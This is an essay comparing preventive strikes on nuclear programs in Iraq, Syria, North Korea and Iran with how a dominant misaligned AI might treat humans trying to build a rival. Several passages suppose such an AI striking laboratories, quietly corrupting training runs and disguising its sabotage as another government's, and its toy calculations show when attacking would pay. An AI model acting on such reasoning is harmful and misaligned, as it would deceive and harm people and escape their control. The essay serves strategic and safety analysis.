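Like Fearon, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro expect a preventive strike only if the attacker fears a shift in power that would hurt it more than striking would. In *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), they show that such strikes needn't happen if states can see what others are building, because a state that knows it would be attacked for building a weapon doesn't start. But a state that can build in secret may hope to finish the weapon before its enemy finds out. The enemy knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon program exists.

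In an invented example, an attacker expects to lose 20 if its opponent gets a new weapon. If the attacker is certain that the opponent is building one, it will accept a loss of up to 20 from a strike that is sure to work. If it only suspects this, the loss it will accept is smaller. The table shows how strong its suspicion must be before attacking is the better choice.

| Cost of striking | Chance that a strike ends the program | Suspicion needed |
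|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | It never attacks |
| 15 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

An attacker that can strike reliably and with little loss to itself will therefore attack innocent opponents more often. In the last row, it might attack an opponent that has a 94% chance of being innocent. If a dominant AI could destroy human laboratories while losing little, people who promised not to train a rival could not prevent an attack just by keeping the promise. They would also have to convince the AI that they were almost certainly keeping the promise.

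The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a similar mistake, though a far more harmful one. The United States and its allies said that Saddam was reviving his nuclear program, among other weapons programs. American investigators later concluded that he had ended the nuclear program in 1991. Before the invasion, inspectors had reported finding no evidence of a revival, but Iraq had deceived inspectors throughout the 1980s, so its denials were hard to believe. A dominant AI would likewise find it hard to believe denials from people who had once hidden a training run from it.

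Israel knew where the Osirak reactor was, who had built it and roughly what it could do, but it could not know how Iraq would use it in five years. The future use of a large data center is just as uncertain, because one can run hospital software one month and train a rival AI the next. Letting the AI inspect the data center might therefore reveal a target without providing much reassurance.

*Nuclear Politics*, by Debs and Monteiro, gives people another reason to worry. It concludes that weak states without a protector can't get nuclear weapons, because they can't deter an attack while they are still building them. Strong or well-protected states can deter an attack, but may not feel threatened enough to want the weapons. People facing a dominant AI would be weak, and would have no protector unless another AI took their side.

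### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

Saddam responded to the raid by spending more on his nuclear program. He brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* puts the increase at only tenfold, but it treats the raid as an example of an attack that succeeds militarily and makes the attacker less safe in the long run.

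Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the treaty that banned Iraq from having nuclear weapons, so that inspectors would keep visiting the ruined reactor while work on a bomb continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to spread out their factories and hide sources of heat from reconnaissance. By August 1990 the Iraqis had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

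Historians disagree about how much of this would have happened anyway. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route to the bomb. Whether there was an earlier program is disputed. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist, wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but a former weapons inspector who once worked with Hamza came to think that he exaggerated.

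Tamsett argues that the raid usefully delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Without Osirak, Iraq had to switch from making plutonium to enriching uranium, which it never mastered, and it had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors and the French would have prevented Iraq from making plutonium in any case. He adds that by 1991 Iraq's scientists had still not solved several design problems that they would have faced with either material, such as how to make the explosives that compress the bomb's core.

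Reiter's argument is stronger if France would have cut off the fuel, which nobody can now test. But even on Tamsett's account, Israel was lucky. The program stopped because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost a war to an American-led coalition and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. If he had not invaded, Israel might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq about thirteen years after the raid.

Extending the earlier example shows how a successful raid can backfire. Suppose a visible program has a 20% chance of producing the weapon, and the attacker's expected loss from leaving it alone is 4. A strike that adds a loss of 1 but cuts the chance to 5% lowers the total expected loss to 2, so the attacker should strike. If the strike instead drives the program underground, where it has a 25% chance of success, the total is 6, and the attacker should have waited.

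Israel's other raid on a reactor went better. In September 2007 it destroyed one that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders complained. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's government to avoid a public response.

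*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer in *International Security*, offers a possible explanation for the difference. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, and may not find a foreign supplier willing to help it again. A country that has mastered most of the technology can rebuild faster, and officials who have invested in the program will want to, so an attack may make a bomb more likely. This is only a hypothesis, since the brief counts just three such targeted attacks, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway during the Second World War.

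### When states attack nuclear programs

Most governments that worry about another country's nuclear program don't bomb it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then used statistical analysis to see what distinguished these cases from the rest.

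They found that attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

The last finding fits poorly with what some leaders said. In the 1980s India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation, and in 2007 President George W. Bush declined to order a US strike on al-Kibar because he expected "severe blowback". One possible reason for the mismatch is that the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered, so an attack called off at the last minute for fear of the consequences still counts as one that a state took seriously.

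A misaligned AI's interests would by definition diverge from humanity's, and people might already have tried to shut it down. Data on governments can't show how an AI would respond to these conditions, but the findings suggest that the threat of retaliation alone might not protect a laboratory.

Sobek, Foster and Robison studied the timing of conflict across many countries. They argue that a nuclear program changes a state's bargaining position slowly, which gives its opponents the chance and a motive to settle their grievances by force before the program is finished. Their data support this. A rival AI that took a year to train would likewise leave a dominant AI plenty of time to use force before the training finished.

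### What would survive a strike on AI laboratories

Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would delay the rest of the program, unlike Iran, whose program was spread over many sites when Israel and the United States attacked it. Humanity's ability to build a rival AI falls between these cases. Large data centers, chip factories and power stations are fixed targets, and some are very hard to replace. After 1981 Iraq could buy centrifuge technology from West Germany, but if an AI destroyed the few factories that make advanced chips, people would have no one left to buy from.

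The rest of what people would need to build a rival AI is much more like the knowledge that Iraq kept. Trained engineers, published methods, saved open-weight models and the chips in small data centers could all survive a single raid. The raid might make a large training run impossible for years but leave people able to carry out a small one.

People who survived such a raid would also know that the AI was willing to attack them. They would probably stop using its services, split their chips among many sites and try to hide the heat and electricity use, as the KGB taught Iraq to do. Instead of watching a few large projects whose staff used its tools every day, the AI would have to look for dozens of small ones run by people who wanted a rival more than before.

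Hiding a project can slow it down, though. Iraq's secret route to the bomb was slower than plutonium production would have been with a suitable reactor, and a scattered training project would probably be slower than one in a single data center. A delay would help an improving AI more than it helped Israel. Israel gained little because Iraq's bomb would have been about as dangerous in 1994 as in 1985. But an AI that doubled its strength every few months might need only a year's delay to become strong enough that a rival of the kind people could build would no longer threaten it.

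In the last example, the attacker's expected loss was 6 if it struck and drove the program underground, and 4 if it left the program alone. Suppose the delay gives the AI time to grow until it would lose only 4 to a rival instead of 20. Striking then means losing 1, plus a 25% chance of losing another 4, for an expected loss of 2. This is less than the expected loss from leaving the program alone, so the AI does better to attack, even though the attack makes a rival more likely.

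A dominant AI might also be able to do more than Israel could. Israel could bomb one building, but it couldn't occupy Iraq or watch every laboratory there for the next ten years. An AI that controlled enough robots, networks and cameras could seize the chips, delete the saved models and keep track of everyone who knew how to use them.

An AI trying to prevent a rival would not have to kill the people able to build one. Iraq's nuclear program ended after the country's defeat in 1991, though most of its scientists were still alive. Jafar, Hamza and at least two of their colleagues later described their work in public. Iraq did not fully comply with the inspections that followed its defeat, and Fuhrmann recounts that the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in January 1993 to punish it. The victors had years of inspections inside the country after 1991, backed by sanctions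 and force, which Israel did not have in 1981.

An AI that expected to gain even firmer control soon might decide against a limited strike, because it would only warn people to start hiding their work on a rival AI.

### A proposal for states to sabotage each other's AI projects

Some strategists already want governments to threaten each other with strikes like this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction.

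"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, and that each could prevent it. A government would begin by spying on the rival's project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centers with malware, then cut off their power, and finally bomb them. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race for dominance. The paper also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

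Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this would work between the United States and China. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project, and bombing a data center would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think a government might take the risk, as Kennedy risked war over Cuba, if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

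Judging a rival's progress may be the hardest part. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, expect sabotage to be an unreliable deterrent because governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had got, and a project might recover from the damage. Debs and Monteiro's condition makes the difficulty of judging progress look more dangerous, because a government that can't see inside a rival's project may attack a harmless one or wait until it is too late.

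The doctrine would have mixed effects against a dominant AI. Governments that had practised sabotaging training runs might be able to slow the AI's growth and better protect their own projects. But data centers in remote places would also be easier for the AI to attack, so it would need less evidence that they were training a rival. The AI could also make its sabotage look like another government's. A government that expected its enemies to interfere with its training runs might retaliate against one of them and never suspect the AI.

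## North Korea's 1994 offer to freeze its reactors

North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States is the clearest case of a weak party using an unfinished weapon as both a threat and an offer. The used fuel in its reactor at Yongbyon contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and North Korea could threaten to extract the plutonium or offer to leave it where it was. The United States planned a strike much like Israel's on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but then made a deal instead. North Korea left the plutonium in the fuel for eight years in return for oil and a promise of new reactors.

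### The crisis and the strike plan

North Korea joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1985. It extracted some plutonium in 1989 and did not honestly declare all of it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal that June after talks with the United States. In the spring of 1994 it shut down a reactor and began unloading the fuel rods. Leon Sigal recounts in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* that the IAEA had failed to get the access it needed to find out how much plutonium the country had already made.

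William Perry, the American defense secretary, ordered a plan to bomb Yongbyon with conventional weapons. Ashton Carter, then one of his assistant secretaries, described the plan to the Senate in *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003). The planners were very confident that they could destroy the reactor and bury the plutonium without spreading radioactive material, even if the reactor was running. The strike would have set the program back many years.

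They worried about the war that might follow. North Korea had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of guns aimed at Seoul. Carter expected the United States and South Korea to win within weeks, but with "many, many tens of thousands of deaths", as he put it in Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003). South Korea's defense minister told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable that the National Security Archive released.

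North Korea's leaders would have brought about their own destruction by retaliating, and Carter thought the United States should tell them so in advance. But nobody could assure President Clinton that they would hold back, so their guns deterred the strike anyway, much as Schelling's theory would predict. Carter himself thought the risk was worth taking, so the guns might not have deterred a different government.

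On June 16, according to The Daily Beast, Perry was briefing Clinton on how to defend South Korea against an attack that might come soon. That day, former President Jimmy Carter called the White House from North Korea with an offer from its leader, Kim Il Sung, to freeze the work at Yongbyon.

### What each side promised

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on October 21, 1994. The text, which the IAEA circulated as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, divides the exchange into steps.

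| When | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze its reactors and related plants, with IAEA inspectors watching | Nothing beyond a letter from Clinton about the reactors and oil |
| Within three months | Lower barriers to trade | Lower barriers to trade; begin oil deliveries that would rise to 500,000 tons a year |
| Before the key nuclear parts arrive | Comply fully with IAEA inspections and account for its past plutonium | Build a significant part of the new reactors |
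| On completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the old reactors and plants | Finish reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts |

The new reactors would use a light-water design, which is less convenient for making bomb material. North Korea also agreed to store the existing fuel rods safely and never to extract their plutonium on its own soil. The United States promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

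These terms went further than the treaty, which lets a country extract plutonium as long as it accounts for it. Carter recalls that American negotiators expected North Korea to ask why it couldn't do what Japan did. They had instructions to answer that North Korea posed a special threat.

Dividing the exchange into steps reduced the commitment problem, because neither side had to give up all its leverage at once. North Korea kept its old reactors while it waited for the new ones, and its partners could withhold important parts of the new reactors until it had accounted for its plutonium. But this arrangement also left North Korea only a few months from extracting the plutonium, and it put the hardest obligations on both sides last.

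Clinton could not promise much on behalf of Congress or South Korea. In his *Letter of Assurances* (1994), he committed "the full powers of my office" to arranging the reactors and fuel. But Congress controlled American spending, and his opponents won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. South Korea was supposed to pay about $3 billion for the reactors.

### Volpe's theory of the middle zone

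In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a country has the most bargaining power when its ability to build a bomb is moderate. If it has too little ability, others won't believe its threat to build one, and if it has too much, they won't believe its promise to stop.

Volpe argues that the best time for a country to bargain is when it first becomes able to make plutonium or enriched uranium. His *Threatening Proliferation* (2018) gives two reasons why going further brings diminishing returns. The country has to do more to prove its good intentions, for instance by dismantling more equipment or admitting more inspectors. Nuclear programs also become harder to reverse as they mature.

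The book tests this on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. In an earlier dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Volpe used archives and interviews to find cases where governments deliberately used nuclear technology to bargain, then assessed how advanced their programs were. In the 1960s, when its program was at an early stage, Japan used the possibility of a Japanese bomb in its campaign to recover Okinawa from the United States. North Korea was willing to make a strong promise in 1994, but by 2007 it had tested a bomb and was reluctant to disable its program. Iran's case suggests that a country with an advanced program can still reassure others if it makes large sacrifices at the start for modest rewards.

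The comparison between 1994 and 2007 is the most useful because the country and its opponent were the same. It is not a clean test, because the first deal had collapsed by 2007, which gave both governments reason to distrust a second one however advanced the program was. Volpe also accepts that countries stop short of a bomb for other reasons, including technical problems and indecision, so a pause alone is weak evidence that a government is bargaining.

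Matthew Fuhrmann puts more weight on what a country does with its technology. His *Influence without Arms* (2024) develops a theory of latent nuclear deterrence and argues that latency can also win a country influence. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, the country must have sensitive technology, such as the ability to enrich uranium to weapons grade, and must keep its program restrained. Countries that do both tend to get more favorable policies from their adversaries, while those that actively pursue a bomb often meet entrenched opposition and may provoke a preventive strike.

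Fuhrmann supports this with statistics as well as cases. In *Reaping Rewards* (2024), he estimates how becoming latent affects a country's fatal military disputes, crises and foreign policy preferences, and the deployment of American troops.

In 1994 North Korea did not show the restraint Fuhrmann advises, and the United States came close to bombing it, which fits his warning. North Korea still got a deal, as Volpe's theory would predict, but its artillery gave it time to negotiate. If Fuhrmann is right, humans would do best to keep the ability to train a rival AI without starting to train one. Volpe's theory gives them more reason to take the first visible steps, because a threat to build something they have never come close to building may not be believable.

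Even a believable threat may not bring concessions. When Carter and Perry reviewed American policy after 1998, they advised against "tangible rewards" for good behavior because these would encourage more blackmail. A dominant AI might likewise refuse to make concessions to one laboratory if it expected ten others to make the same demand.

### How the deal fell apart

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. Carter estimates that without it North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by 2003. He had helped make the policy, so he had a reason to defend it, but inspectors verified that the reactor stayed off.

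The rest of the agreement went badly. By January 1996 the United States was having trouble financing the oil. In 1997 an IAEA official told American auditors that North Korea had "not fully accepted" inspections. In 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan and threatened to extract the plutonium after all. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing them.

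In October 2002 American envoys accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Americans said North Korean officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In late December North Korea lifted the freeze at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

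In the American account, North Korea broke the deal first. The freeze covered only the reactors and related plants at issue in 1994, but the Agreed Framework also required North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries renounced uranium enrichment. Carter says the enrichment work began while the plutonium program was frozen, so it was not a response to the events of 2002.

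In the other account, the United States broke the agreement first. It had promised to lower trade barriers within three months, but a 1998 State Department paper still treated sanctions relief as a reward for further cooperation. The historian Bruce Cumings argued in the London Review of Books (2003) that President George W. Bush later appointed critics of the agreement, who set about dismantling it with exaggerated intelligence. The Arms Control Association also published an account blaming hard-liners in Washington, drawing on the recollections of Charles Pritchard, a former American envoy.

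North Korea's breach was clearer, since it had promised outright to give up enrichment, while the United States had committed only to a "target date" and "best efforts" on the reactors. But American delays probably came first. Carter and Perry admit that after 1994 the United States, having got most of what it wanted at the beginning, turned its attention to Bosnia and Haiti. An AI that had stopped worrying about a rival might similarly lose interest in its side of a bargain.

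Whoever was to blame, the collapse left the United States worse off. Ending the deal over the uranium program also ended the freeze on the plutonium program, which was the more immediate threat. The fuel rods could yield plutonium within months, while the uranium program was still years from producing a comparable amount of bomb material. North Korea then moved the rods. The Harvard Crimson reported that Carter told a Harvard audience the military option was much less available because nobody knew where the plutonium was.

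### Whether AI training has a middle zone

The middle zone in Volpe's theory begins with making bomb material, which is hard to hide because it takes large plants. North Korea could stop a few months short of a bomb while inspectors watched. AI training may have no comparable stopping point, because people can resume a paused run almost at once and nobody knows when in training the model would become dangerous to a dominant AI.

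The table extends the invented example in which a dominant AI conceded up to 8 out of 100 to humans who couldn't build a rival. As the human project advances, it does more damage in a war, but a secret rival also becomes more likely in peacetime.

| Stage of the project | What it takes off the AI's value of war | Risk of losing everything to a secret rival in peacetime | Most the AI will concede |
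|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0% | 8.0 |
| Early | 1 | 0% | 9.0 |
| Middle | 5 | 2% | 11.2 |
| Late | 8 | 10% | 6.7 |
| Early or late, equally likely | 4.5 | 5% | 7.9 |

People get the best terms when the rival AI is midway through training. But if training jumps from early to late and the existing AI can't tell which stage the rival has reached, people do slightly worse than they would with no rival project.

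A middle zone might still exist if people assembled the chips and staff for a large training run and let the AI confirm that the run had not begun. North Korea's uranium program shows the weakness of this plan, since inspectors at Yongbyon could not rule out work elsewhere. That hidden route was slower than the one the country had frozen, but a hidden route to a rival AI may be faster because it could start from an open-weight model.

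### What would shield the laboratories

North Korea's artillery, rather than its unfinished nuclear weapon, protected Yongbyon, which American bombers could probably have destroyed in a day. Carter and Perry later used this to argue to North Korea's leaders that they didn't need nuclear weapons because their conventional forces already made war so unpleasant. Although the artillery deterred an attack, it had not brought North Korea any oil or reactors, and the plutonium gave the country something to trade for them.

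Human laboratories would need similar protection while they bargained. The obvious candidate is a threat that armies would bomb the dominant AI's data centers or power companies would cut off their electricity. North Korea's guns were in place before the crisis, and there were too many to destroy before they fired. A power switch would not offer the same protection if the AI could disable it through the power company's software. Missiles controlled by people and isolated computers might, at least until the AI had spread its hardware widely enough to survive an attack. That could happen within a few years, whereas Seoul stayed within range of the guns throughout the freeze.

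The AI's need for human workers could also protect the laboratories, if those workers would stop running its power stations and chip factories after an attack on the laboratories. The workers would have to agree to this in advance, and the AI could try to bribe or replace them.

Neither shield would protect much against sabotage. North Korea could have retaliated after an air raid because it would have known who bombed it. If a dominant AI quietly corrupted a training run, people might take the failure for an ordinary bug, and few governments would bomb data centers or cut off their own electricity on a suspicion.

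## Iran from the 2015 nuclear deal to the 2026 war

North Korea secretly worked on uranium while inspectors watched its reactor. Iran, by contrast, agreed in a 2015 deal to limit its nuclear program, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018 and has since joined Israel in two bombing campaigns against Iran.

### The terms of the 2015 deal

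Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, or enrich the uranium, by spinning it as a gas. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3–5% that most nuclear power stations need or the roughly 90% that bombs need.

On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in a resolution that includes the deal's full text. In the table, the earlier figures for centrifuges and uranium come from a summary by Senator Manchin's office, and the breakout times are the Obama administration's estimates.

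| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years at Natanz, 15 at Fordow |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% at its peak | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | At least a year | About 10 years |

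Breakout time here means the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer.

A rough calculation explains the one-year figure. Producing enough 90% uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. About 900 of those units had already gone into the 300 kilograms that Iran could keep. Each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 centrifuges would need about a year to do the remaining 4,500 units.

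The deal gave the two sides unequal remedies. Any other party that accused Iran of cheating could go to the Security Council if about five weeks of consultation didn't settle the matter. The Council would then vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief, so any permanent member could bring back UN sanctions with a veto. If the United States broke the deal, Iran could complain, but its only further remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. The United States also qualified its promise not to reimpose sanctions with the phrase "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress".

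### How inspection worked and what it found

IAEA inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day. Instruments measured enrichment levels continuously, and electronic seals signaled whether anyone had opened them. The inspectors could also track uranium from the ore plants for 25 years and monitor centrifuge rotors for 20, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed its own secret supplies of uranium and rotors.

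Sites that Iran had not declared were harder to inspect. Iran had 14 days to satisfy the inspectors. If it failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it. The United States and its European partners held the five votes needed for a decision, so Iran could not block a visit, but it might have 24 days to clean up the site first.

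In March 2018 the IAEA reported that its inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had attached about 2,000 seals. Its cameras there took hundreds of thousands of images a day, about half of its worldwide total.

Iran made its largest concessions before it got any sanctions relief. By January 2016 the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A later UN report, reproduced by Iran Watch, found that Iran was keeping to the limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 3.67% enrichment, and was not enriching uranium at Fordow.

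President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the deal on May 8, 2018. The Times of Israel's *IAEA says Iran keeping ‘nuclear-related commitments’ under deal* reports that he accused Iran of lying about its nuclear ambitions. The next day, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was subject to "the world’s most robust nuclear verification regime" and had kept its commitments, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Says Iran Abiding by Nuclear Deal* reports that he said much the same in March 2019, ten months after the United States withdrew.

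Amano's finding covered only the deal's limits and the nuclear material that Iran had declared. The IAEA was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared material. Some critics also objected to what the deal allowed. The Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that from the eighth year Iran could build and stockpile advanced centrifuges, which would give it a "surge capacity" once the first limits expired.

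### Enrichment as pressure

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them one at a time. In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and the 3.67% limit on enrichment. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, and began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2021 it withdrew much of the extra access it had given inspectors.

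Iranian officials said they would reverse these steps if the United States lifted its sanctions again. President Biden kept most of the sanctions, and talks to restore the deal failed.

Enriching uranium to 60% shortened Iran's breakout time far more than one might expect, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the work it needs to reach 90%. Starting with 60% uranium, the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could make enough 90% uranium for a bomb in about five days, not counting the time to rearrange their pipes. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched to 90%.

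Iran could expand so quickly because the deal had let it store its spare centrifuges instead of destroying them. People who promised a dominant AI not to train a rival could likewise keep their chips in sealed storage, ready to use if the AI broke its own promises. Iran's experience suggests this may not be enough, because restarting the centrifuges restored its leverage but did not win back the deal.

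### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time since 2005. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*).

Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one, but the United States joined Israel's attack. In twelve days, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the new one, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the program.

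Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. In September 2025, UN sanctions returned through a procedure in the 2015 deal, which the United States had left seven years earlier.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran were negotiating over Iran's nuclear program in February 2026. Western analysts thought Iran was willing to dilute or export its most enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief and protection from attack. On February 28, with the talks still under way, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

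The United States and Israel gave many reasons for attacking Iran. Israel's defense minister called the war a pre-emptive attack to remove threats to his country. Trump cited Iran's nuclear program and its support for armed groups, and called for a change of government. American and Israeli officials also mentioned Iran's missiles and its killing of thousands of protesters in January. Trump had told Congress that Iran had restarted the nuclear program that he had earlier said was obliterated. The IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, though by then it could not see most of Iran's nuclear material.

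Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to the oil market on record. A ceasefire in April led to talks in Islamabad. After the talks failed, the United States blockaded Iran. On June 17, the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. Both blockades ended, but the ceasefire collapsed on July 8.

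Talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work "never got off the ground", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On November 12 Trump suggested he didn't need a deal. Five days later, American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site, as JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports.

### What is left of the program

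In November 2026 the IAEA could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The material may be under rubble, in tunnels at Isfahan or somewhere else. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels but not what they carry.

The enrichment plants seem to be in poor condition. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The new plant at Isfahan is the main uncertainty, since no inspector has ever entered it and diplomats can only guess at its exact location.

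It is hard to judge how much expertise Iran has lost. Israel has killed several of its leading nuclear scientists, but a country that ran thousands of centrifuges must have trained many more people.

Accounts of the inspectors' access also conflict. Some earlier reports said Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged site after June 2025, while JNS counts only one visit, to the Bushehr power station in September 2026. Iran says inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and the United States meets its demands.

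For the attackers, bombing has so far been less effective than the 2015 deal at controlling Iran's uranium. Under the deal, Iran gave up 98% of its stockpile in 2015 and 2016 while inspectors watched. After two bombing campaigns, material sufficient for nine or ten bombs is missing from any account available outside Iran. But the bombing did wreck the plants, which the deal had left standing.

### Whether latency caused the attacks

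Iran may have brought the attacks on itself by staying close to a bomb without building one. Both attackers named the nuclear program as a reason and bombed its plants, but neither did so while Iran was within the limits of the deal.

Latency alone can't explain why the attack came in June 2025, because Iran had already been enriching uranium to 60% for four years. Israel had spent part of that time fighting Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran's allies, and had exchanged strikes with Iran itself in 2024. The 2026 war is even harder to explain by latency, because the known enrichment plants were already in ruins and Trump also wanted a different government in Iran. The missing uranium could have been either a reason or an excuse to attack again.

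Others conclude that Iran should have built a weapon. Its ability to build one deterred neither attack. A threat to finish the weapon after an attack is weak when the attack also destroys the factories. Iran's power over oil shipping didn't prevent the war either, but it probably did more than the ability to build a weapon to bring the United States to the memorandum in June, much as North Korea's artillery had protected its reactor.

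A finished bomb might not have prevented the 2026 war either. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and Iran still fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2026. A bomb might have discouraged an attempt to overthrow Iran's government, but trying to build one could have brought the attack sooner. Iran's ability to build a bomb may have prevented earlier attacks that nobody knows about.

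The best-supported explanation is that the deal worked until the United States left it. Inspectors verified that Iran kept to the limits, and Iran exceeded them only after American sanctions returned. If the deal had survived, Iran could not have accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in its declared plants without inspectors noticing.

The 2015 deal was fully in effect for only 28 months. Its limit on centrifuges at Natanz would have expired in January 2026, six weeks before the war, though its limits on enrichment and stockpiles would have lasted until 2031. An American president who wanted to change Iran's government might have attacked even if Iran had kept every promise.

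### Inspections as a source of targets

Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The Business Times points out that both attacks followed critical findings by the IAEA. In November 2026 Iran also objected to a $20 million American reward for information about its nuclear work, saying it might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

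No public evidence shows that inspectors passed along information about targets. Foreign governments knew about Natanz and Fordow long before the deal, and had satellites and spies. Inspectors could still have unintentionally helped an attacker, because their reports described what each plant contained and how fast it was working.

The deal also concentrated Iran's centrifuges, which made them easier to count and to bomb. It restricted uranium enrichment to Natanz for 15 years and put the spare centrifuges into storage in a hall there. Iran had spread out its enrichment again by 2025, so the attackers did not get the full benefit of this concentration.

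The one enrichment plant that inspectors never saw is the only one whose fate is unknown. This may be a coincidence, since the plant is probably in tunnels that the attackers bombed anyway. But a government watching these events could reasonably conclude that hiding a plant is safer than declaring it.

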